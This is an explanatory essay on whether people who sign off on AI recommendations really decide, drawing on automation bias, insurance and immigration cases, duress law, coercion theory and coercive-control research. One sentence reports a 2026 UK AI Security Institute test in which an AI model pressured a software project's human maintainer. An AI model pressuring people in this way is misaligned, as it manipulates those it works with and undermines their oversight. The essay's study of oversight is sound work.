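# Who decides when a person signs off on an AI system's recommendation

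## Human approval of AI recommendations and the question of who decides

Human approval of AI recommendations means that an AI system's output takes effect only after a person signs off on it. For example, doctors approve prescriptions that a system has drafted, immigration officials accept or reject proposed actions, and insurance staff confirm the refusal of claims. The *approver* is the person who must sign off, and an *override* is any choice they make that departs from the recommendation. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system and sets the approver's targets, time and information. The *vendor* is the company that builds or supplies the system.

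Lawmakers often treat the approver as a safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. It also warns that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Review is usually called *meaningful* if the reviewer is able and free to reach a different result and their judgment affects what happens. Review that exists on paper but has no real influence on outcomes is usually called *token review* or rubber-stamping.

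Sometimes the person who signs off is clearly not deciding. ProPublica reported, based on corporate documents, that doctors at the American insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that let them reject a claim without opening the patient's file. Most approvers do open the file and sometimes disagree with the recommendation, which makes it much harder to say whether they are deciding anything.

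Older fields have faced a similar problem. The law of duress deals with agreements made under threat. Research on coercive control covers domination inside relationships, and the philosophy of relational autonomy covers how other people support or damage a person's capacity to govern herself. No established literature seems to apply all three to people who approve AI recommendations, so whether their tests apply there still has to be argued and checked.

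### One record, three reviewers

In a hypothetical case, an insurance reviewer handles 1,000 claims a month. The AI system recommends refusing 300 of them and paying 700. She overturns 15 of the refusals and 5 of the payments, so the insurer refuses 290 claims and pays 710. She has 90 seconds for each claim, or 25 hours a month, and she sees the system's summary first.

Her overrides come to 2% of the total. At least three different people could have produced that record:

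- Reviewer A has a manager who marks her down for overrides. She notices more mistakes than she corrects, and overrides only where the mistake is too plain to let pass.
- Reviewer B could override as often as she liked and nobody would mind. But she no longer trusts her own judgment, and when the file and the summary disagree she assumes that she has missed something.
- Reviewer C studies each file, forms a view of her own, and agrees with the system 980 times.

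An auditor with only the monthly totals could not tell the reviewers apart, because a 2% override rate would be expected from a very good system and also from a frightened reviewer. The auditor also could not tell whether the 20 overrides were correct. Even C is not an ideal case, because she has the same time limit as the others and reads the same summary first, and 90 seconds may not be enough to study an insurance claim.

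### In the loop and on the loop

People who design or regulate AI systems usually describe the approver as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining them by the human's causal role. A human is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them.

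At level 5 of an older scale of automation levels, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts automatically. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, although the scale presents it as one more step towards automation, because if the human does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

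In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions after the fact, and from then on they check a weekly sample. In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician is in the loop for the first 100 patients and on the loop afterwards. They would call the later stages asynchronous, because a physician who finds an error then can correct the system's future behavior but is too late to stop the prescription she is reviewing.

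This taxonomy places anyone whose sign-off is mandatory in the loop, however routine the sign-off becomes. It therefore cannot distinguish between Reviewers A, B and C, who are all in the loop. A reviewer can be necessary for a claim to be decided at all without influencing how it is decided. If the insurer removed the claims reviewer without replacing her, no claim would be decided. If it replaced her with a colleague who approved everything, 980 of the 1,000 outcomes would stay the same.

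Baum and Laux accept this. For them, someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, is in the loop but is not an overseer. They reserve the term "human oversight" for monitoring by a person on the loop whom the organisation has prepared for the task and who can intervene. One employee can hold both roles, but they expect problems when she does, because she is then checking a process she takes part in.

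Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor. A robot's control system contains a loop because information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out, but a decision about a claim does not normally return to where its information came from. They think the phrase "human in the loop" now serves mainly to reassure, much as "greenwashing" does for environmental claims, and that people should instead ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes any difference. Their complaint about rhetoric seems fair, but the distinction between a gate and a switch does not depend on the loop metaphor.

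### Authority and automation bias

Economics offers a better vocabulary for the gap between signing and deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated *formal authority*, "the right to decide", from *real authority*, "the effective control over decisions". In their model of bosses and subordinates, overload and urgency are among the things that determine how much real authority a subordinate has. The approver is something like the boss. She holds the right to decide, but she has 1,000 files and depends on the system for information about them. The comparison is imperfect because she has a boss of her own, who can take that right away.

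An approver can lose real authority without any pressure from superiors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the claims reviewer pays a fraudulent claim that the system passed. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows the machine's advice, as when she refuses a valid claim because the system recommended it.

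The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that the bias also affects AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. It is unclear whether a 90-second limit makes the bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, reports that some studies found people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found they relied on it less.

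Measuring the bias in a real workplace is awkward too. *Stuck on Suggestions* takes a strict method from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues: count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. This requires a record of the person's judgment before they saw the output. The claims reviewer sees the summary first, so her employer could not apply the method without changing the order of her work.

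Automation bias is only one explanation of a low override rate. It poorly describes Reviewer A, who sees the errors and lets them through for the sake of her appraisal. It may fit Reviewer B, although she doubts herself as much as she trusts the machine. Reviewer C may not be biased at all.

### Where a decision can settle before the sign-off

If the approver does not decide, the decider could be the AI system, the deployer or the vendor. The system has no right to decide, and it counts as deciding only in the sense that the outcome follows from its output. But people at the vendor and the deployer choose much of what shapes that output, and much of what the approver can do with it. They make these choices at several points before she opens a file.

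One is the threshold, the score above which the system recommends refusal. Suppose someone lowers it so that the system recommends refusing 400 claims a month instead of 300. If the reviewer still overturns 5% of refusals and about 0.7% of payments, final refusals rise from 290 to 384. That adds 94 refusals, compared with the 20 outcomes she changed herself, and she may never hear about the adjustment. (A reviewer who weighed each file would presumably overturn more of the extra refusals, so the assumption fits A and B better than C.) Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review results over time and redesign or retrain the system. People working at the systemic level may have far more influence over refusals than anyone reviewing individual claims.

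Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle have formed the same judgment independently, or whether her judgment depends on how the machine presents the case. The claims reviewer has the whole file, so in principle her judgment is independent. In practice she has 90 seconds, so she may never see a fact that the summary leaves out.

Defaults can also influence a decision by making one choice easier than the other. The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends actions in immigration cases, including deportations. The campaign group Privacy International found from disclosed documents that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. The Home Office replied, in a statement quoted by the UK's information regulator, the ICO, that the tool only provides recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that there are no targets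 for either. Both accounts can be true. An office without targets can still make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, and that may be enough to sway a tired official with a long list of cases. Neither account shows how many decisions the extra work changes.

Quotas are the most direct way to make staff follow an algorithm. The Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ, 2024) summarised an investigation by the news site STAT into NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need in a nursing home for rehabilitation. It told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection, and later tightened this target to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. A spokesperson said that the algorithm "is not used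 to make coverage determinations" and is only a guide, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% target. The dispute is still in court. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

### Cause, freedom and answerability

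People who ask "Who decided?" are often asking three questions at once: who caused the outcome, who was free to choose otherwise, and who should answer for it. All three arise, for example, when a reviewer signs off on an AI system's recommendation to refuse a valid claim.

For A, B and C alike, the person's signature, the vendor's model and the threshold were all necessary to the outcome. They differed in how free they were to decide otherwise. A could have overridden the recommendation, but she would have suffered for it. B would not have suffered, but she could not take her own disagreement seriously. C was free to override it and simply made a mistake. C seems to owe the claimant an explanation for that mistake, and A's manager surely owes at least part of one. B's case is harder, and much may depend on how she came to distrust herself.

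The questions are separate but related. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't blame me* that accounts of moral responsibility typically require both that a person contributed causally to the outcome and that she understood the situation well enough. They also ran an experiment on how responsible people feel when a machine narrows their options. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last round every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash.

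Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who could select two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Participants with one action could still reject it, but rejecting it could not save the drone, and participants in all groups rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices to keep people feeling responsible.

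Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last round, whether they had one action or six, yet those with more actions reported more responsibility shortly afterwards. Felt responsibility seems to depend on apparent choice at least as much as on real choice. The participants were lay people in a simulation with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to professionals. Still, the claims reviewer always has two working buttons, so her sense of having decided is weak evidence that she did.

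### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, other people can also blame someone who had only limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error, by which they meant the operators and not the designers or the managers. The operators'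 actions did make the accident worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless, but she argues that attention did not extend beyond them.

She finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so the failure could only be the pilot's. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misclassified her and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. The local police chief still said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might be charged.

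An operator attracts blame when it looks as though she could have stepped in, so not every failure produces a crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, and because the operators had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

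An approver always looks as though she could have stepped in, because stepping in is her job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose work has become checking a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends drugs that the patient should not take, the nurse is blamed for missing the error. Reviewer A is in much the same position, because her name is on every refusal and her manager penalises her for preventing them. Reviewer C is not, because she really could have stepped in. However, Elish expects crumple zones mainly after well-publicised accidents, whereas people learn of wrongful insurance refusals through individual letters. Years may pass before anyone outside the company asks who was responsible, and by then it may be easier to identify who signed a refusal than who set the threshold.

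## Duress in law and philosophy

Duress is pressure that gives a person a legal way out of something she signed or did. A person threatened into a contract can ask a court to set it aside, and a person threatened into a crime may have a defence. Reviewer A's manager marks her down for overrides, so she signs refusals she believes are wrong. Her case resembles ones that judges have long dealt with, and philosophers have used many of the same cases to work out what coercion is.

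### The three elements of economic duress

English judges once recognised duress only when the threat was to a person's body or, in some cases, her goods. Since the 1970s they have also recognised *economic duress*, in which the threat is to someone's money or business. The UK Supreme Court gave the leading statement of the law in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021).

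Times Travel, a travel agency in Birmingham, sold almost nothing except tickets to Pakistan on the country's national airline, then the only one flying there directly from the UK. Several agencies said that the airline owed them commission, and some sued. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract, and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The airline offered a new contract on condition that the agency gave up its claims for past commission. The agency signed a week after the cut. The airline had refused to let one of the agency's two directors take a draft away to read carefully and get legal advice.

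Times Travel later asked the courts to set the new contract aside so that it could recover the commission. Its largest claim was for about £1.2 million. The judges agreed that someone who pleads economic duress must establish three things:

- The other party put illegitimate pressure on her.
- The pressure caused her to enter the contract.
- She had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

The airline did not dispute that its pressure had caused the agency to sign, or that the agency had no reasonable alternative. The judges therefore had to decide whether the pressure was illegitimate, and all five held that it was not. The airline had a legal right to give notice and to cut the allocation. Lord Hodge, who wrote for four of the five, explained that English law has no general duty of good faith in negotiating contracts and no general rule against exploiting a stronger bargaining position.

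He found only two situations in which English courts had treated a lawful threat as duress. In one, someone uses his knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative to extract a benefit. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes him drop the claim. In *Borrelli v Ting*, for example, the former chairman of a collapsed company withheld information from its liquidators, used forgery, and used his influence over shareholders' votes to block the liquidators' funding until they promised not to pursue him. The airline had bargained hard but had done nothing like this.

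Lord Burrows reached the same result by a different test. He would treat a lawful threat as illegitimate if the person making it had deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe in the claim or defence behind the demand. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the agency's case failed this test because the airline genuinely believed it did not owe the money. The trial judge had found that belief sincere but wrong.

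### The elements applied to the three reviewers

Nobody is pressuring Reviewers B or C, so neither could plead duress. Reviewer A is under pressure, but her employer is probably acting lawfully. Employers may generally set targets and appraise staff against them, and on Lord Hodge's approach a harsh use of a lawful power is not enough to establish duress.

Lord Burrows's test would require a closer look at the insurer. It made A vulnerable by giving her 90 seconds for each claim and having someone who dislikes overrides appraise her work. If its managers honestly think the system's refusals are correct, there is no bad faith. The case for bad faith is much stronger if their own audits have shown that many refusals are wrong and they penalise overrides anyway. Four of the five judges rejected this test, so it would not help A in court, but it is still a good question to put to a deployer.

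An insurer that sincerely overrates its AI system would probably be protected, because its mistake is honest. Its position seems similar to the supplier's in *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*, an earlier case that the UK Supreme Court discussed at length. The supplier honestly but wrongly believed that a customer owed it £17,000 for a stolen consignment of cigarettes, and it obtained the money by threatening to withdraw the customer's credit. The Court of Appeal found no duress.

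The legal test for whether pressure caused someone to agree depends on the kind of pressure. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), the managing director of an Australian company signed a deed buying out its former chairman, who had threatened to have him killed. The director also had business reasons for signing, but the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some other countries, ruled for him. Because the threat was to his person, it only had to be one of his reasons for signing, even if he might have signed without it. Economic duress is harder to prove. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press gives the standard as at least "but for" causation, which means that the victim would not have agreed without the pressure.

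Suppose A notices 50 mistakes in a month, corrects 20 and lets 30 pass. She thinks of her appraisal each time she lets one pass, but ten of the 30 involve such small sums that she would have let them pass anyway. The pressure caused all 30 under the *Barton* test, but only 20 under the but-for test. If A's manager also took over C's team, C would face the same pressure, but it would cause none of her 980 agreements, because she would have agreed with the system anyway.

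Whether A has a reasonable alternative depends on what she would lose if she got a bad mark. If she would lose only a small bonus, a judge could reasonably expect her to accept the loss. But giving in may be her only realistic option if she would lose her job and no other employer nearby would hire her. She might also be able to complain to someone above her manager, but that helps only if that person has the power to protect her and answers before her next appraisal.

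### Pressure from an employer

Courts have considered a few cases that are closer to A's. In *R v Attorney-General for England & Wales* (2003), the claimant was a soldier in the SAS, an elite British regiment. After other members of his patrol published books about a mission, the Ministry of Defence told him to sign a confidentiality agreement or leave the regiment and return to his original unit. This was a considerable demotion, which the army generally used as a punishment. *Who Dares Whinges* (2003), a note on the case, remarks on how odd it was for a soldier trained to withstand torture to plead duress. He lost because the Ministry could lawfully move him and had a good reason for wanting the agreement, not because of his toughness.

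An employee in Ontario came closer to winning in *Stott v Merit Investment Corp* (1988), which Lord Hodge also discussed. A manager at his investment firm confronted him without notice and required him to sign a contract to pay off a client's debt to the firm. He had no chance to think it over or consult a lawyer, and he had good reason to fear for his job. The court would have given him a remedy if he had not later behaved as though he accepted the contract. Later acceptance is supposed to count only once the pressure has stopped. The pressure on a reviewer lasts as long as her job does, so under that rule, signing hundreds of files a month would not count as accepting her situation.

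The two cases differ largely in what the employer demanded. The soldier's employer wanted him to keep secrets, which is a normal part of a soldier's job. The investment firm wanted its employee to pay someone else's debt. Many philosophers make a similar distinction. In *Coercion*, Kiener describes the view that "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is a legitimate proposal, whereas a demand for sex backed by the same threat is not.

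A's job, at least on paper, is to review claims and overturn wrong recommendations. When her manager marks her down for a correct override, he penalises her for doing that job, though he would presumably say he is only asking her to do it. The penalty may still be lawful, but it is hard to defend as ordinary discipline.

### Criminal duress and reasonable firmness

Criminal courts apply a stricter test, because they are deciding whether to excuse harm to a third person. The leading English case is *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). A man who had taken part in a burglary said he did so because of threats to harm his family. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed that the defence requires a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant, his family or someone for whom he reasonably feels responsible. The threat must be the direct cause of the crime, and the defence fails if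 he could reasonably have taken evasive action. It also fails if he chose to associate with criminals and should have foreseen the risk of threats. English courts also ask whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, with the defendant's characteristics, would have given in.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, has a similar standard in section 2.09. It excuses a person who commits a crime because someone used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" could not have resisted. The Code does not require a threat of death or serious injury. According to *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* (Wright, 2022), US federal courts do require such a threat, and it must be immediate. They also reject the defence if the defendant had a reasonable and legal alternative.

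A bad appraisal falls far short of all these tests, so A would have no defence if wrongly refusing a claim were a crime. B and C would have none either, since nobody threatened them. The idea of reasonable firmness is still useful outside the criminal courts. If one reviewer in ten gives in to a manager's displeasure, she may be unusually timid, and the deployer may need to support or replace her. But if nine in ten give in, their replacements probably will too, so the deployer would have to change how it treats overrides.

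In *R v S & ORS* (2003), the appellants had hijacked an Afghan aircraft, which eventually landed at Stansted, near London. The court ruled that a defendant can rely on duress if he reasonably believed that he faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even if the threat did not exist. A reasonable but mistaken belief can also affect reviewers in an office. If a well-liked colleague often overrode the AI system's recommendations and then lost her job, the other reviewers might reasonably conclude that the two were connected and stop overriding, even if the real reason was a budget cut.

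### Whether a coerced person chooses

Judges used to describe duress as pressure that overcomes a person's will, which would mean that A does not really decide. In the Privy Council's *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), Lord Scarman treated duress as a coercion of the will that cancels consent. If this were right, we would find out who decided by looking for evidence that A's will had failed.

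The House of Lords had already cast doubt on the idea in a criminal case, *DPP for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975). Lynch had driven a group of gunmen to a place where they killed a policeman, and he said they would have shot him if he had refused. The House allowed accomplices to murder to plead duress, a ruling it reversed twelve years later. Several of the judges also explained that a person in Lynch's position knows what he is doing and intends to do it, and that he chooses to drive because the alternative is worse.

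The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah applied this reasoning to contracts in 1982. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint makes a deliberate choice, and the more the gun frightens her, the more determined she is to hand the money over. If duress meant the absence of a will, the worst threats would be the hardest to count as duress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that Aquinas and Hobbes, centuries earlier, also thought an act done from fear could be voluntary, and Hobbes concluded that "covenants extorted by fear are valid".

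Modern judges have kept the first part of this view and rejected Hobbes's conclusion. Two of the judges in *Barton* wrote, "Absence of choice in this sense does not negate consent in law". Consent fails only if the law does not accept that kind of pressure. In a later case, Lord Diplock said that the victim of duress may understand the contract perfectly well but can withdraw her consent because of how the other side obtained it.

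So A does choose, and she could give a sensible reason for approving a bad refusal. But she did not choose her options, because she would like to correct the mistake and keep her good appraisal, and her manager has made it impossible to do both.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a formal model of when AI systems benefit people and when dealings with such systems go morally wrong, for instance through coercion. In the model, a person has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c* and social conditions *s*. The way she chooses to use her resources, *f*, gives her a collection of activities and states, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* she could reach through her choice of *f*. A's manager has removed from A's set the option of correcting a bad refusal and keeping her appraisal. B's set may have shrunk too, if confidence in one's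 own judgment counts as a personal characteristic, as strong legs do in one of the paper's examples. The model can therefore record a loss of freedom for B even though she faces no threat, which the law of duress cannot do.

### Nozick, Wertheimer and Anderson on coercion

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the analysis of coercion from which most later work starts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, one person coerces another if and only if all of the following hold:

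- The coercer aims to stop the target from doing something.
- The coercer communicates a claim to the target.
- According to the claim, if the target does it, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to her than not doing it.
- The target finds the claim credible.
- The target does not do it.
- Part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely.

A's manager seems to meet these conditions whenever A lets a mistake pass partly because of her appraisal. He does not meet them for the 20 recommendations she overturned, because she was not deterred. Nozick's account can therefore be used to judge whether A was coerced on a particular file, but not whether she is coerced in her job as a whole. The account also requires the manager to have communicated a claim to A, and it is debatable whether he has done so if he has never mentioned overrides and she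 has worked out the pattern from her last three appraisals.

Nozick noticed a further difficulty but did not resolve it. Earlier coercion may make an action so unthinkable that the target no longer considers it, and it is unclear whether she is still being coerced into not doing it. If A's manager marks her down for long enough, she may stop looking for mistakes. She would then have nothing to suppress, and her reasons for approving each file would no longer include her appraisal. By Nozick's conditions she would no longer be coerced, even though the coercion had been most effective at that point.

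Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline situation. A threat would leave the target worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought that when these two baselines differ, we should use the one the target prefers, which makes this proposal a threat.

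Baselines matter for approvers because deployers can describe the same scheme as a penalty or a reward. Suppose an insurer has always paid its reviewers a £200 monthly bonus, and now withholds it from anyone who overrides more than 2% of recommendations. Compared with what the reviewers are used to, this is a threat. A second insurer has never paid a bonus, and introduces a £200 one for reviewers who stay at or below 2%. This looks like an offer, although reviewers at both companies now lose £200 if they go above 2%. To choose between the two descriptions, someone has to say what a reviewer should receive for honest work.

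Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) drew on American case law, accepted that such moral judgments are unavoidable. He set out two tests. First, the coercer's proposal must be wrongful, in that the coercer would leave the target worse off than she ought to be. Second, the target must have no acceptable alternative, which he also regarded as a moral question. As Kiener explains it, the second test is whether the victim is morally entitled to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle him to kill, but a threat to cut off his arm may entitle him to damage a car.

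The manager's treatment of A plausibly passes the first test, if A ought not to suffer for a correct override. Whether it passes the second depends on the file. A is probably entitled to let the refusal of a £30 claim stand if overriding it would lose her her job, but she is not if she would lose only a little goodwill and the claimant would otherwise go without cancer treatment. She may therefore be coerced on some files and not on others, even under the same manager and the same rule.

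Scott Anderson thinks these theories pay too much attention to the victim. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he argues that Nozick's conditions on the coercer are so weak that they barely distinguish an armed robber from a bookseller who raises his prices. A child with a toy water pistol could also meet them. The robber differs in his power. He has a gun, people know what guns do, and he may well get away with using it. Coercers can also draw on power that others have displayed, which is why a convincing imitation gun often works.

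This approach suits the study of approvers because an outsider can examine a deployer's power without knowing what a reviewer was thinking. An auditor could find out who writes the appraisals, how they affect pay, whether anyone can appeal, and what happened to the reviewers who used to override the system most often. The weakness is that every employer has power over its staff. Reviewer C's employer could dismiss her too, but her agreement is still her own. Evidence of power shows only that a deployer could make approvers comply, so showing that it did also requires some evidence about the approvers.

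### Whether the concept is too vague to use

Wertheimer's tests leave a lot to judgment, and some lawyers think the whole concept does too. Chapman (2012), in *Canadian Contractual Duress and Criminal Duress*, calls both the contractual and the criminal law of duress "currently in disrepair". Wright goes further and argues that lawyers should stop using the idea of coercion because they have no reasonably definite understanding of it in any context.

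He asks how likely it must be that the coercer will carry out the threat, and why the threat must be immediate if it is credible and the victim cannot escape it. He also asks why American courts accept a threat to property as a reason for a lighter sentence, but not financial hardship, however severe. He then imagines a defendant who was eager to commit the crime anyway. This defendant could meet every element of the federal test as judges usually state it, even though the threat did not change what he did.

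Mitchell Berman, a legal theorist whom Kiener discusses, has a more moderate view. He denies that there is a single concept of coercion, because people make claims about coercion for different purposes. They may want to condemn the person who made the threat, to excuse the person who gave in, or to show that her consent was invalid. A threat to break someone's window unless he kills a stranger is wrong, but it does not excuse the killing.

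Berman's distinction removes much of the confusion in A's case. Her manager may be wronging her, and she may still deserve some blame for the refusals, because a bad mark is a weak excuse for denying someone treatment. Neither judgment settles whether her sign-off should count as a review. Wright is probably correct that "Was A coerced?" has no determinate answer, but an auditor could investigate the questions he raises about a threat's likelihood, severity and effect without defining coercion.

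### What happens to an approver who says no

Even a perfectly clear law of duress would not protect the person harmed by a coerced sign-off. In a contract case, the person who gives in to the threat also suffers from the agreement, and the remedy releases her from it. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a bank hinted that it would prosecute a man for forgery unless his father took on the debt. The father signed and got relief. When A signs a refusal, the loss falls on a claimant who has never met A's manager. Proving duress might help A, but it would not get the claim paid. To challenge the refusal, the claimant would need legal doctrines that trace a decision past the person who signed it.

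In every duress case, judges have to answer what would have happened to the person if she had refused. A similar question applies to approvers, even though duress does not carry over to them as a legal claim. It asks what happens to an approver if she overrides the system, compared with what happens if she approves.

It matters how the burden of overriding a recommendation compares with that of approving it. A reviewer may lose no pay or rank by overriding but still have to spend more time, as at the UK Home Office, where only rejecting a recommendation requires an explanation. It also matters whether the burden depends on the reviewer being wrong. A deployer can reasonably hold reviewers to account for careless overrides, just as it can for careless approvals, but a burden that also falls on correct overrides is much harder to justify.

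A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Let *p* be the reviewer's own estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose she loses 10 points for any mistake, whether she approves a bad recommendation or overrides a good one. To minimize her expected loss, she should override whenever *p* is above 50%. Now suppose her manager also deducts 8 points for every override, right or wrong. She then loses an average of 8 + 10(1 − *p*) points if she overrides and 10*p* if she approves, so she should override only when *p* is above 90%. This is roughly how A behaves. If the manager deducts 10 points instead, she should never override.

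These figures assume that every mistake is discovered, but a wrongly refused claimant may not appeal, and the insurer may never learn of the error. If only half of wrong approvals are discovered, the reviewer loses 5*p* points on average by approving, and the 8-point deduction is enough to stop her from overriding at all. Real reviewers do not calculate like this, and many care about claimants as well as their own marks. Still, a deduction that a manager thinks of as a gentle nudge may require reviewers to be nearly certain that a recommendation is wrong before they override it.

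In most workplaces the pressure comes from the deployer. A vendor can design an interface that makes overriding slower, but it does not write the approver's appraisal or set her pay. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, however, an AI model itself pressured the human maintainer of a software project.

The question about refusal quickly identifies A, but it does not separate B from C, since both could truthfully answer that nothing would happen to them. If B lost her confidence because a supervisor spent years telling her she was too slow to understand the files, she may never have been threatened. An investigator who looked only for threats would conclude that she was as free as C. To see the difference, he would have to examine how the supervisor treated her over those years and look for patterns of control that do not depend on a specific threat.

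## Research on coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of domination in which one partner governs the other's daily life through rules, monitoring, isolation and dependence, usually backed by violence or the fear of it. The American sociologist Evan Stark developed the idea, notably in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, to explain how someone can lose her freedom even when few of her partner's acts look serious by themselves. The comparison has limits, since people who approve AI recommendations are not victims of domestic abuse. But this research addresses unspoken pressure and damage to a person's confidence in her own judgment, both of which the law of duress handles badly.

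### Patterns and incidents

Police and courts have traditionally viewed domestic violence as a series of separate assaults and judged its seriousness by the harm each one does. Stark and Hester's *Coercive Control* (2019) describes the results in Northumberland, in northern England, where Hester had studied policing. More than 96% of calls about domestic abuse led to no conviction or punishment. Many of the men were repeat offenders, but the police treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face criminal sanctions after his 50th offence than after his first.

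Official statistics had a similar flaw. Analysts of the national crime survey counted no more than six crimes per victim, which undercounted crimes against the women attacked most often. When other researchers removed this cap, they found that violent crime against women had been rising since 2009, because a growing share of victims were reporting very frequent attacks.

Stark holds that abusers obtain compliance by making the victim afraid and by denying her the rights, resources and liberties she would need to refuse. *Defining Coercive Control in Law* (Wiener, 2024) gives an example of the second method that a list of assaults would not include. A police officer interviewing a woman at home noticed a dog bowl on the kitchen floor but no sign of a dog. The woman explained that this was where she ate her supper.

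An approver's decision log is also a list of incidents. Each bad refusal that Reviewer A approves looks like an ordinary judgment call. The pressure on her becomes visible only if someone compares many months of her files with her appraisals.

### Dutton and Goodman's model

In 2005 the psychologists Mary Ann Dutton and Lisa Goodman published a model of how coercion works between partners. Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt used it to build a questionnaire in *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence* (2005). The model defines coercion as a demand linked to a credible threat of negative consequences for not complying. A coerced person still chooses, as a person under duress does, whereas force leaves the target no choice.

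A domestic violence adviser told Wiener about a case that shows most of the steps. A man strangled his wife almost to death with a bathroom towel on their honeymoon. He was not violent again in the next six years, but whenever there was tension he fetched a towel and put it on the table, and she gave in.

First, the abuser *sets the stage*. He may do this by leading his partner to expect punishment, as this husband did on the honeymoon. He may also create or exploit vulnerabilities, for instance by running up debts in her name, or wear down her resistance by separating her from her friends. Or he may encourage her to depend on him emotionally and then exploit that dependence.

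The *demand* and the *credible threat* come next. The abuser does not have to state them openly, and they can come years apart. The towel conveyed both without words. A demand can also be so vague that the victim cannot be sure of meeting it, such as a demand not to make him angry.

The abuser then needs *surveillance*, because he can punish disobedience only if he finds out about it. He might phone constantly or check the mileage on the car. His partner's belief that he will find out can be enough.

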